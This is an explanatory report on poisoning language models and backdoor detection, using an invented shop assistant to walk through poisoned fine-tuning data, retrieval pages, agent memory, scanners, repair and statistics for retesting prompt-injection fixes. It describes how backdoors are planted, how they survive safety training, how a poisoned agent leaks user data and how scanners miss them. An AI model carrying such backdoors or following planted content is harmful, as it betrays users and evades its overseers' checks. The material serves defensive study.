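A company that fine-tunes a model usually has far less data than a pretraining run, so a few dozen bad examples can be enough to poison the model. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor with about 50 examples whose answers contained only the word "Sure". When a prompt contained the trigger, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters output "Sure" and then answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly replied "Sure" and stopped. A reviewer who checked the training data only for harmful answers would have missed these examples.

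In these experiments the attacker writes both the request and the answer. A customer of the shop controls only the ticket, because staff write the reply. To poison a model trained on closed tickets, the customer would also have to get staff to send bad replies. A contractor who prepares the examples controls both the ticket and the reply, so the contractor is the greater danger.

Adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes one case. The researchers told a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists made for other users, it answered him in German 72%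 of the time and everyone else in English.

The likely explanation is contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link the German habit to the task and leave the name without effect. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the habit, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers describe this with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

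L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. In the experiment, the model also produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

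The formula doesn't cover every case, since one model learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. But a shop's tickets are a concern because nearly all of them have the same format, so thousands of clean tickets could supply the contrast that makes a few odd ones effective.

Draganov and colleagues found instead that the hidden favouritism they planted depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Together, the studies rule out any general safe limit, whether a count or a percentage.

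### User feedback

Developers often continue training a model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers marked to show which is better. Some of these judgements may come from the public, for instance through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. An attacker with many accounts could then rate bad answers highly.

Poisoning preference data seems to take more effort than poisoning the fine-tuning examples directly. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which an attacker who controlled less than about 5% of the preference data could not create a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers in general. If the same share applied to a shop with 4,000 ratings, the attacker would need about 200 false ones. A few fake accounts could supply these if the shop didn't limit ratings per customer.

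Clean preference data can also undo earlier poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But the same kind of training barely affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agent, where the attack's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. This may be because the preference data in both studies taught models to avoid harmful answers. The first backdoor made the model give such answers, while the second made the agent run a command, which the data did not cover.

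### Downloaded weights

A company that runs an open model on its own computers has to trust whoever published the file. The file can have two quite different problems.

Some model file formats can hold program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. Malicious code hidden there can take over the computer before the model is used, even if the model itself is sound. This is an ordinary software attack, and a format that stores only numbers prevents it.

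A model with poisoned behaviour contains no malicious code, so loading it is safe and a numbers-only format gives no protection. The harm begins when the model answers or calls a tool. Zhang and Pei (2026) built an example in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. Their attacker publishes a model fine-tuned for a specialist field, such as medicine or live streaming. When a user's question contains certain ordinary words from that field, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server, disguised as a web search. The server's replies can then lead the agent to ask the user for more. The attack needs an agent with stored personal details and free access to outside servers, so restricting the agent to approved servers would block it unless the attacker controlled one of them.

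The altered version of Cline is a real case of software poisoning. Cline is a program, not a model file, and the attacker did not have to change any model's weights. The studies of poisoned behaviour all use models that researchers poisoned themselves, so they show what an attacker could achieve but not how often criminals try.

### The retrieval store

Poisoning a retrieval store requires no training run. A planted page takes effect as soon as the search index includes it.

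A few planted pages are enough to change an answer because the search passes only the top results to the model. Suppose a shop's wiki has 20,000 pages and each search returns five. To change the answer to one question, an attacker only has to outrank the pages about that question. If planted pages take all five places, the model receives no correct evidence, however many correct pages the wiki contains.

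PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, was the first systematic demonstration of poisoning the documents a language model retrieves. According to *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, each planted document had one part that made the search return it and another that led the model to the attacker's answer. With five documents for each targeted question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. At that rate, changing the answers to 20 questions would take 100 documents. The method is therefore better suited to falsifying one valuable answer, such as a refund limit, than to corrupting everything the assistant says.

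Newer attacks are designed to use fewer, more natural-looking documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows the attacker only one document per question. It counts a retrieval as successful if the search returns any planted document, even one written for a different question, so its retrieval figures may overstate the attack's success. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes attacks in which a language model writes the false documents, which removes the odd wording that exposed some earlier ones. Like the false refund policy on the shop's wiki, these documents contain no instructions for a filter to find. A program that checks only how the text reads may miss a false policy that an employee who knows the real one would spot at once.

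### An agent's saved memory

Some agents save notes from one conversation to use in later ones. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats this memory as another store that an attacker can poison, with effects that may last across sessions.

Suppose the shop's assistant keeps notes on customers, and one customer falsely writes that a manager has agreed to refund her without the usual photographs. If the assistant saves this as a fact, her next ticket can be worded innocently and still get a refund without photographs. A tester who reads only the second ticket will not see the attack. The lie affects only her own refunds if each customer has separate notes, but it can change how the assistant treats other customers if the assistant saves general lessons for use with everyone.

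The shop can reduce this risk by saving only facts that its own records confirm, and by storing who supplied each note and when. If somebody discovers the lie, the shop can find and delete everything else from the same customer.

### What a client of a vendor's model still faces

Many companies never train or download a language model. Instead, they send text to a vendor's model over the internet and receive the output. They are still at risk of poisoning, but they don't control some of the points where it can enter.

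| Entry point | Does such a client face it? | Who can repair the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Yes, through the vendor's model | The vendor |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes for the vendor's data; for its own only if it pays the vendor to fine-tune on it | Whoever chose the data, usually by retraining |
| User feedback | Yes, if the vendor trains on it | The vendor |
| Downloaded weights | Not for the vendor's model, but yes for any detector or search model it downloads | The client, by replacing the file |
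| Retrieval store | Yes, if it has one | The client, by correcting the page and the index |
| Saved memory | Yes, if the agent keeps any | Whoever runs the memory, by deleting the notes |

The client can investigate the last two rows directly if it runs the data stores itself. It can ask what checks the vendor runs on its training data, but it normally can't confirm the answer. The shop rents a model and fine-tunes it on old tickets, so it can inspect the tickets but not the vendor's training data. If its assistant starts approving strange refunds, staff should search the wiki and the saved notes first, because a false page takes minutes to correct. If the cause is in the tickets, the shop has to remove the bad ones and fine-tune again from the vendor's original model.

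## Testing for poisoning and judging the defences against it

A shop can't remove bad tickets from its training data until somebody finds them, or at least shows that the model learned something from them. The available tests depend on whether the assessor can see the training data, the model's weights, or only its outputs. Each published method works on only some kinds of poisoning, and none can certify that a model is clean.

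### Tests on the training data

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, who wrote or approved it, and when it entered the collection. For a support ticket, that means the customer's account, the employee who wrote the reply, and any later edits. Once somebody finds one bad ticket, they can use the record to pull everything else from the same account, though the record doesn't detect poisoning itself. Testers can check the record by picking 50 examples at random from the training file and tracing each one back to the original ticket. Any example they can't trace counts as a finding, even if the text looks harmless.

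Filters catch poisoned text only if it looks odd. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, a 2026 study of models that handle both text and images, a scanner for gibberish caught 70% of prompts whose trigger replaced letters with look-alike characters, but only 4% to 6% of those whose trigger was an inserted word. The scanner flagged none of the 100 clean prompts.

Filters do better when the planted text is a separate, recognisable passage. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers hid passages in documents to make an agent save false memories, then asked language models to mark where each passage began and ended. Two of the models marked roughly the right text in 92% to 98% of cases. A filter this precise can cut out the passage and keep the rest of the document. But all the passages came from 20 templates, so this was a static test.

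The shop knows its own refund policy, so unlike these filters, it can search for replies that broke the policy. This search should find many of the examples that could teach the assistant to overpay, but it would miss those that look innocent on their own, such as answers containing only the word "Sure".

Testers can also find out how easily an outsider's text reaches the training file. Suppose they submit 40 harmless tickets through the ordinary web form, each describing a plausible fault in an appliance with a different invented model name. Staff answer and close the tickets as usual. When the shop prepares its next training file, the testers search it for the invented names and find 25 of them. At that rate, an attacker who needed 50 tickets in the file would have to send about 80.

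The marked tickets should read like real ones. If the testers used strings of random characters, a filter might remove them and still let an attacker's natural sentences through. The testers should record where each missing ticket was lost, and delete the others before training begins. This test shows only whether tickets can reach the training data, not whether the model would learn anything harmful from them or whether staff would send the bad replies an attacker needs.

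### Why a backdoored model passes an accuracy test

An accuracy test on 1,000 old tickets can't reveal a backdoor triggered by an invented word, because none of the tickets contains that word, and adding another 10,000 old tickets wouldn't change that.

Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers.

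In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues measured how little a backdoor affects a model's results on ordinary tests. They trained about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with clean models trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by at most about 2.5%.

One of the four tests, TruthfulQA, was more revealing. It checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs, and scores moved by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor suppressed refusals and rose when it made the model speak negatively. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. However, an assessor can recognise a shift only by comparing the model with a matched clean one, which they assume the defender doesn't have. A shop that fine-tunes its own assistant could make a clean model by training a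 second copy on tickets it trusts.

### Microsoft's scanner

An assessor who has the model's weights can try to recover the trigger from them. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner for this. The scanner works in four steps and needs no training data or prior knowledge of the trigger.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. Poisoned models often respond by writing out the examples that poisoned them, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
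2. It searches the leaked text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's replies.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. A model computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a poisoned model, the words of the question draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, because a model that always gives the same reply has little left to choose. Finally, the words the model would normally have written become unlikely. Apart from corrections for empty or repetitive replies, the score is

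L = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention from the question to the candidate, H is the randomness of the output, and D is the scaled log-probability of the normal reply. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. A real trigger lowers all three terms, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L.

The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. These are good results, but the test favoured the scanner. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same fixed reply, a short hostile sentence repeated many times. For the 39 models the researchers poisoned themselves, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gave each model ample opportunity to memorise the trigger. The result doesn't show that the scanner would find a backdoor planted by 250 documents scattered through a huge pretraining set.

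In two of the five misses, the scanner didn't pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, it instead selected pieces of the hostile reply, which also strongly affect the model.

A second experiment used a less predictable backdoor that made models write insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger in five of six models. For this test, the researchers changed the weights in the score and replaced the final check with a program that counts security flaws. So people can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but they still have to decide which harms to check for. A shop would probably want a check that compares refunds with the order price.

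Backdoors tend to respond to inexact versions of their triggers, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token taken at random from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions, and that their work concentrates on fixed triggers.

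Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. It warns that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and can't examine a model that the client reaches only over the internet. A shop that rents such a model would therefore have to ask the supplier to run the scan.

Other researchers have had mixed results with it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned examples. They instead train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Such differences can expose the hidden behaviour because the clean model has had no chance to learn it.

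On eight backdoored models, this method ranked relevant topics near the top of a list of 518. Its scores for the top ten ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.01 or 0.02. However, the researchers had deliberately included some topics close to the triggers, and an assessor whose list lacked such topics might see nothing unusual.

### Searching when the harm is known

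*ToxScreen* tests whether a defender can find an unknown trigger when they have the model's weights and know which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that start with arbitrary tokens and use gradients to find replacements that make the bad behaviour more likely. None ever recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which also work on clean models.

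A much simpler look-up did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the true trigger to the list, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The list of candidates included the actual trigger, so this result is only limited evidence that the look-up can find an unknown one. A real assessor would not know to include an invented name or a four-word phrase. The researchers also put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in the prompt during training. Even with this help, the look-up requires about 3.6 million responses per model.

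The true trigger is also hard to identify in a model that misbehaves easily. On one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the true trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another model, 344 candidates ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, and an assessor should report it even without finding a trigger.

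They also found a way to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. A measure of how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect refusals fell much further for most planted triggers than for jailbreaks. They removed most of the false leads by discarding candidates for which this measure stayed above 80% of its normal value. The filter helps to interpret a list of candidates, but it can't find a trigger that is missing from the list.

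### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A shop that fine-tunes a vendor's model can often query both the original and the fine-tuned version, so an assessor can compare their outputs even without the weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) uses this comparison to look for poisoning that affects a whole task and has no trigger word, such as a bias toward one supplier's kettles.

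The method first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The base model starts a reply to each test prompt, and both models read the same text. At each position, let p be the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next token and q the base model's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q).

Here KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over all possible tokens, and KL(q ‖ m) is the same sum with q in place of p. With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from zero, when the two models give identical probabilities, to about 0.69. If the base model gives two kettle brands a probability of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the average m is 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.10.

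For each of 141 tasks, the method averages this over all positions and prompts, then keeps the three tasks with the highest scores. Harmless fine-tuning can also produce high scores, so the second stage collects replies from both models on those three tasks and looks for strings of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's replies but never appear in the base model's. The method reports poisoning if any such string appears in at least 60% of replies.

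Sun and colleagues tried this on 216 poisoned models from two families, each fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Poisoning found if the assessor already knows the task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
| Complete method reports the correct task | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |

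Many of the misses were weak attacks. The researchers count an attack as successful if the planted text appears in at least 60% of replies on the task. On Llama, the complete method found 45 of the 53 successful attacks but only 11 of the 55 weaker ones. But an assistant that promoted one supplier in half of its product advice would be a serious problem for the shop, even though the attack would count as a failure under this definition.

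The method falsely flagged only one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs. That model had learned from harmless examples to write "make sure" in most of its summaries. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks instead of only those on the short list, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

The assessor also has to think of the right tasks to test. When the researchers took the poisoned task off the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. A shop would need to add refund replies, product advice and its other regular jobs to the list. The comparison also can't reveal poisoning already in the supplier's model, because both versions would behave the same way.

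To test the method against an attacker who knows how it works, Sun and colleagues trained 12 models to vary the wording of the planted text. All 12 attacks became weaker, and the method detected the only two that still reached the 60% mark. However, it had missed an earlier attack that stayed above 60% while rotating among five names for its target, because no single name appeared often enough. It also missed two successful attacks that promoted "Birds", a word the base model already used when writing verse.

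Microsoft's scanner cannot replace this kind of comparison. Sun and colleagues ran it on 18 models poisoned without a trigger, and it flagged none. Because there was no trigger to reconstruct, these models' suspicion scores were no higher than those of clean models. The scanner also missed two of four models that had triggers. However, all 18 models leaked pieces of the planted content in their output, so an assessor who runs the scanner should read the leaked text even if the verdict is clean.

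An assessor may not need the base model to test a code-writing model for poisoning. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, give a model many harmless programming prompts, each followed by a candidate token, and check whether the same insecure structure recurs in the code it writes. Their scanner was over 97% accurate on 117 models. The assessor has to name the types of security flaw in advance, so the scanner can't be expected to find unlisted types.

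### When most alarms are false

One scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, but 13 is too few to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 21%, the chance of no false alarms among 13 clean models would be (1 − 0.21)¹³, or about 5%. One of the clean models also came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies unusually alike.

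Poisoned models are probably rare, so a scanner has the same problem with false alarms as an injection detector. Suppose a company scans 100,000 downloadable models, of which one in 1,000 is poisoned. Its scanner finds 88% of the poisoned models, as Microsoft's did, and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 94,905 |

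Of the 5,083 flagged models, only 88 are poisoned, or about 1.7%. Even if the scanner found every poisoned model, that share would be just under 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to about 47%. But to show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false positive rate is that low, its developers would need to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

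The same scanner is much more useful on a model that the assessor already has reason to suspect. If a shop's assistant has started paying strange refunds and the chance of poisoning is about even, a flag from this scanner raises it to about 95%. Microsoft's scanner also returns the suspected trigger string. Before discarding a model, testers can try the string on new prompts to see whether the change in behaviour is harmful, which should clear most of the false alarms.

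Developers have to measure a detector's false positive rate on ordinary, harmless use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector meant to notice when an agent's poisoned memory makes it send data out. The researchers first measured false alarms on poisoned sessions in which a defence had stopped the theft, and later collected 4,360 harmless sessions. They found that an agent that recalls a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that recalls a secret and emails a thief. The only difference is the recipient's address, which the detector ignored.

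### Repairing a poisoned model

The most dependable repair is to discard the poisoned model and fine-tune the supplier's original again, using only tickets that the shop can trace. If the shop can't tell which of a contractor's tickets are bad, it can leave out the whole batch. Fine-tuning on a few thousand tickets takes little enough work to repeat, but a company that found poison in its pretraining data might face months of work. Retraining won't remove the poison if it came from the supplier's original model.

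Further training on clean examples costs less but is less certain to work. It nearly removed some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Training the models on attacks designed to provoke the bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training is not a reliable way to clean a model, although specialised removal methods can reduce the risk.

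One specialised method plants backdoors with known triggers in a suspect model. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, observe that the unknown backdoors come to resemble the planted ones internally. They then train the model to respond normally, which weakens both. Average attack success fell to 4.41%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who knew a surviving trigger could keep sending tickets until it worked.

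Further training can also do harm. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that is triggered by fine-tuning. A company that downloaded such a model, tested it and then fine-tuned it for safety would switch on the bad behaviour after testing. Testers should always examine the version that will be deployed.

Pruning, the third option, removes or weakens the parts of a model that seem to carry a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for strings that make a model answer harmful requests, then find and weaken the neurons that respond unusually to those strings. They changed only 0.1% of the neurons and report a relative fall in attack success of more than 95%, which would take a rate of 60% to below 3%. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance. Because the search relies on harmful requests that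 a model should refuse, it might not find a backdoor that only changes the size of a refund.

The cruder pruning in *ToxScreen* worked better against some backdoors than others. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made a model's tone negative succeeded more often after the researchers had pruned 90% of the model, in 61% to 81% of cases, even though the model then scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

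*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests one reason why pruning can fail to remove a backdoor. The paper examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing the features that respond to the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

### Retesting after a repair

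Suppose testers know of one trigger that makes a model double refunds. After the model is repaired, they put the trigger in 60 tickets and every refund is correct. This is good evidence that the known trigger no longer works, but almost no evidence of whether the model has a second one. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that plant two or more independent triggers in one model. Other backdoors respond to a topic or a style of writing rather than a trigger word.

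Even for the known trigger, testers should try variations of the string and different positions in the prompt. In tests by Li and colleagues, an invented trigger word got a Llama 2 model to answer 35 of 50 harmful requests, and the word's last three letters alone got it to answer 16. Some of those 16 answers may reflect a general weakening of refusals, which Hughes and colleagues saw in several of their backdoored models. One of Li and colleagues' attacks succeeded 33 times in 50 with the trigger at the start of the prompt and only 9 times with it at the end, although they conclude that position hardly matters. A retest with the trigger only at the end would therefore make a poor repair look more effective than it is.

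Words related to a trigger need testing too. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. If the trigger in a shop's model was the name of one kettle brand, the testers should also try the names of competing brands.

None of this would find a trigger unrelated to the known one. To look for others, the testers can repeat the scan or the comparison with the base model. They can also test the repair method itself. One tester plants ten harmless backdoors of different kinds in a copy of the model, such as an odd sign-off whenever a ticket mentions a certain town. The repair team then repairs the copy without knowing what was planted. If three of the ten backdoors still work afterwards, the shop has good reason to doubt that the same repair removed everything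 an attacker planted.

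## How to tell whether a fix reduced exposure

After a repair, testers usually report the attack success rate before and after the fix. A lower rate, even if calculated correctly, doesn't by itself show that exposure fell. The rate describes one set of attacks in one test, while exposure is what an attacker could achieve against the real system, how often and with what harm. Concluding that exposure fell requires six assumptions: attackers won't adapt to the fix, the sample was large enough, attackers get no more attempts than before, the successes were scored correctly, each success does no more harm than before, and the test matched production.

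### An invented engagement

This example and its results are invented. Testers attack the shop's support assistant in a copy of the system, before the shop has put firm limits on the assistant's tools. They write 60 scenarios, 20 for each of three goals: an undeserved refund to the customer's own card, a refund to someone else's card, and an email that sends the supplier password to an outsider. The attacks arrive in tickets, wiki pages and supplier PDFs. The testers prepare one text for each scenario and send it once. The attacks succeed in 27 of the 60 scenarios (45%).

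The shop installs a detector and rewrites the system prompt. The testers resend the same 60 texts, and none succeeds. The shop's manager wants to tell the board that prompt injection is fixed.

The testers then spend two more days on the repaired version. In each scenario they read the assistant's reply, revise the text and try again, up to 20 times. This time the attack succeeds in 12 of the 60 scenarios, or 20%.

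### Attackers adapt to the fix

The clean retest shows only that those 60 texts have stopped working, and criminals have no reason to keep using them. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with published defences, most of which failed once someone revised the attacks against them.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares known and new attacks on a single model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than the one before it, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Holding tasks back was a good precaution because an attack may work only on the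 few tasks used to develop it.

So the shop needs the adaptive result, but it can't compare that 20% directly with the original 45%, because the 45% came from one text sent once and the 20% from up to 20 revisions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. In one published comparison they examined, one attack method got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the other got a single response. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, but that difference is weak evidence that the first is better.

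The testers then attack the shop's saved copy of the old version in the same way, with up to 20 fresh revisions per scenario, and succeed in 48 of 60 scenarios. The fix therefore cut the adaptive success rate from 80% to 20%. That is a large improvement, and both the manager's figure of zero and the pessimist's comparison of 45% with 20% misstate it. A client who wants this comparison has to save the old prompt, settings and model version before the engineers start work. Even then, a supplier may withdraw a rented model before the old version can be tested.

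### What 60 scenarios can show

If 5% of attacks like those on the original list still worked, testers who tried 60 of them would see no successes about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A result of 0 out of 60 is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the testers would need about 300 scenarios without a success.

For results other than zero, a common choice is the Wilson interval. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, gives it in a compact form. If p̂ is the observed rate and N the number of trials, the ends of the interval are the two values of p that solve

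(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/N,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 successes in 60, the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. For 48 in 60 it runs from 68% to 88%. The two ranges are far apart, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement, but the shop still can't say whether one adaptive attack in eight works or one in three.

Developers' test results also need to be read with the sample size in mind. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a later article by the same outlet show how quickly the figures have improved. The later one reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2.3%. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret, for which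 the same calculation gives a limit of 0.05%. He still advises against using such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because the failed attempts don't guarantee that the next attacker will fail.

Willison's caution is right because the interval accounts only for chance in drawing a random sample from a larger population of attacks. Testers write whatever attacks they think of, and no formula accounts for the attacks they miss.

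Repeating an attack adds little evidence about how different attacks would fare. Suppose the testers had sent each of the 60 old texts ten times and every attempt failed. Entering 600 failures into the formula would lower the limit from about 5% to 0.5%. But a detector that recognises a text on the first attempt will normally recognise it on the next nine, so the extra 540 attempts provide almost no information about a 61st text. The repeats do measure how reliably each text fails, and testers should report that separately from the number of different scenarios.

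*Cortex* applies the same reasoning to adaptive attacks, counting one attack with many rounds of revision as one trial with a fixed budget. The testers' two days on the repaired version may have involved over 1,000 messages, but their sample size is still 60. The effective sample may be even smaller, since 20 scenarios share each goal and a trick that works in one may well work in the others.

When scenarios are run different numbers of times, the overall success rate also depends on how the results are combined. If one scenario succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and another in none of 10, pooling all the runs gives 45%, while averaging the two scenarios' rates gives 25%. Consultants should state which method they used, and use the same one before and after the fix.

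### More tries, and when the formula fails

If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, an attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

That is why a 1% rate becomes 63% over 100 tries.

A repair may change the number of tries an attacker gets (k) as well as the chance that each try works (p). Suppose the shop used to accept five tickets a day from each customer, and an attack worked 3% of the time. A customer who used all five tries had a 14% chance of success each day. The shop then installs a detector and, reassured by it, removes the limit. The attack now works only 0.5% of the time, but a customer who sends 100 tickets has a 39% chance of success. The testers can catch this by reading the limits from the production software before and after the repair, and reporting the success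 rate for the number of tries a real attacker gets.

Measuring that rate is better than calculating it, because the formula often overestimates it. According to The Decoder, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Given the 4.7% rate, the formula predicts 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. CAISI's tests show the same pattern. Across five goals, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% within 25, where the formula predicts almost 100%.

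The likely reason is that an average hides differences between scenarios. If each try has a 2% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average is 1%. At least one of 100 tries will then succeed in only 43% of scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% chance, because half the scenarios stay safe however many times the attacker tries.

The number of tries an attacker gets also affects the choice between two repairs. Suppose repair A completely closes 54 of the 60 scenarios and leaves six in which the attack always works, while repair B lowers the chance of success to 2% per try in all 60. On a single try, the average success rate is 10% with A and 2% with B, so B looks five times better. Over 100 tries, the rate is still 10% with A but rises to 87% with B. A is therefore much better against an attack that a customer can easily repeat,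 and engineers know which six scenarios to work on next.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found such a reversal between two real attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on one try but better within 15. The researchers also offer a way to predict large numbers of tries from small ones. They assume that the chances vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If F(n) is the share of requests on which at least one of n tries succeeds, then for large numbers of tries

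F(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − F(n)) × (n/N)ᵃ,

where a depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. The smaller a is, the more slowly the rate climbs. With 100 tries per request, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate.

As a rough illustration, the Opus 4.5 figures for ten and 100 attempts fit an *a* of about 0.25, which would put the rate at 1,000 attempts at about 79%. Two points are too few to trust this estimate, but it is more believable than one that already reaches 99% at 100 attempts.

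The simple formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because it assumes that every try is equally likely to work. A customer who rereads each refusal and rewords the ticket has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. The formula can overestimate the chance of success if the shop locks an account after three flagged tickets, which limits the number of tries unless the customer can open another account.

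Newer models start from much lower attack success rates. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% within 15 for the earlier Opus 4.8. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. A shop could therefore benefit more from changing its model than from any detector, but a published rate is useful only if the number of attempts is given.

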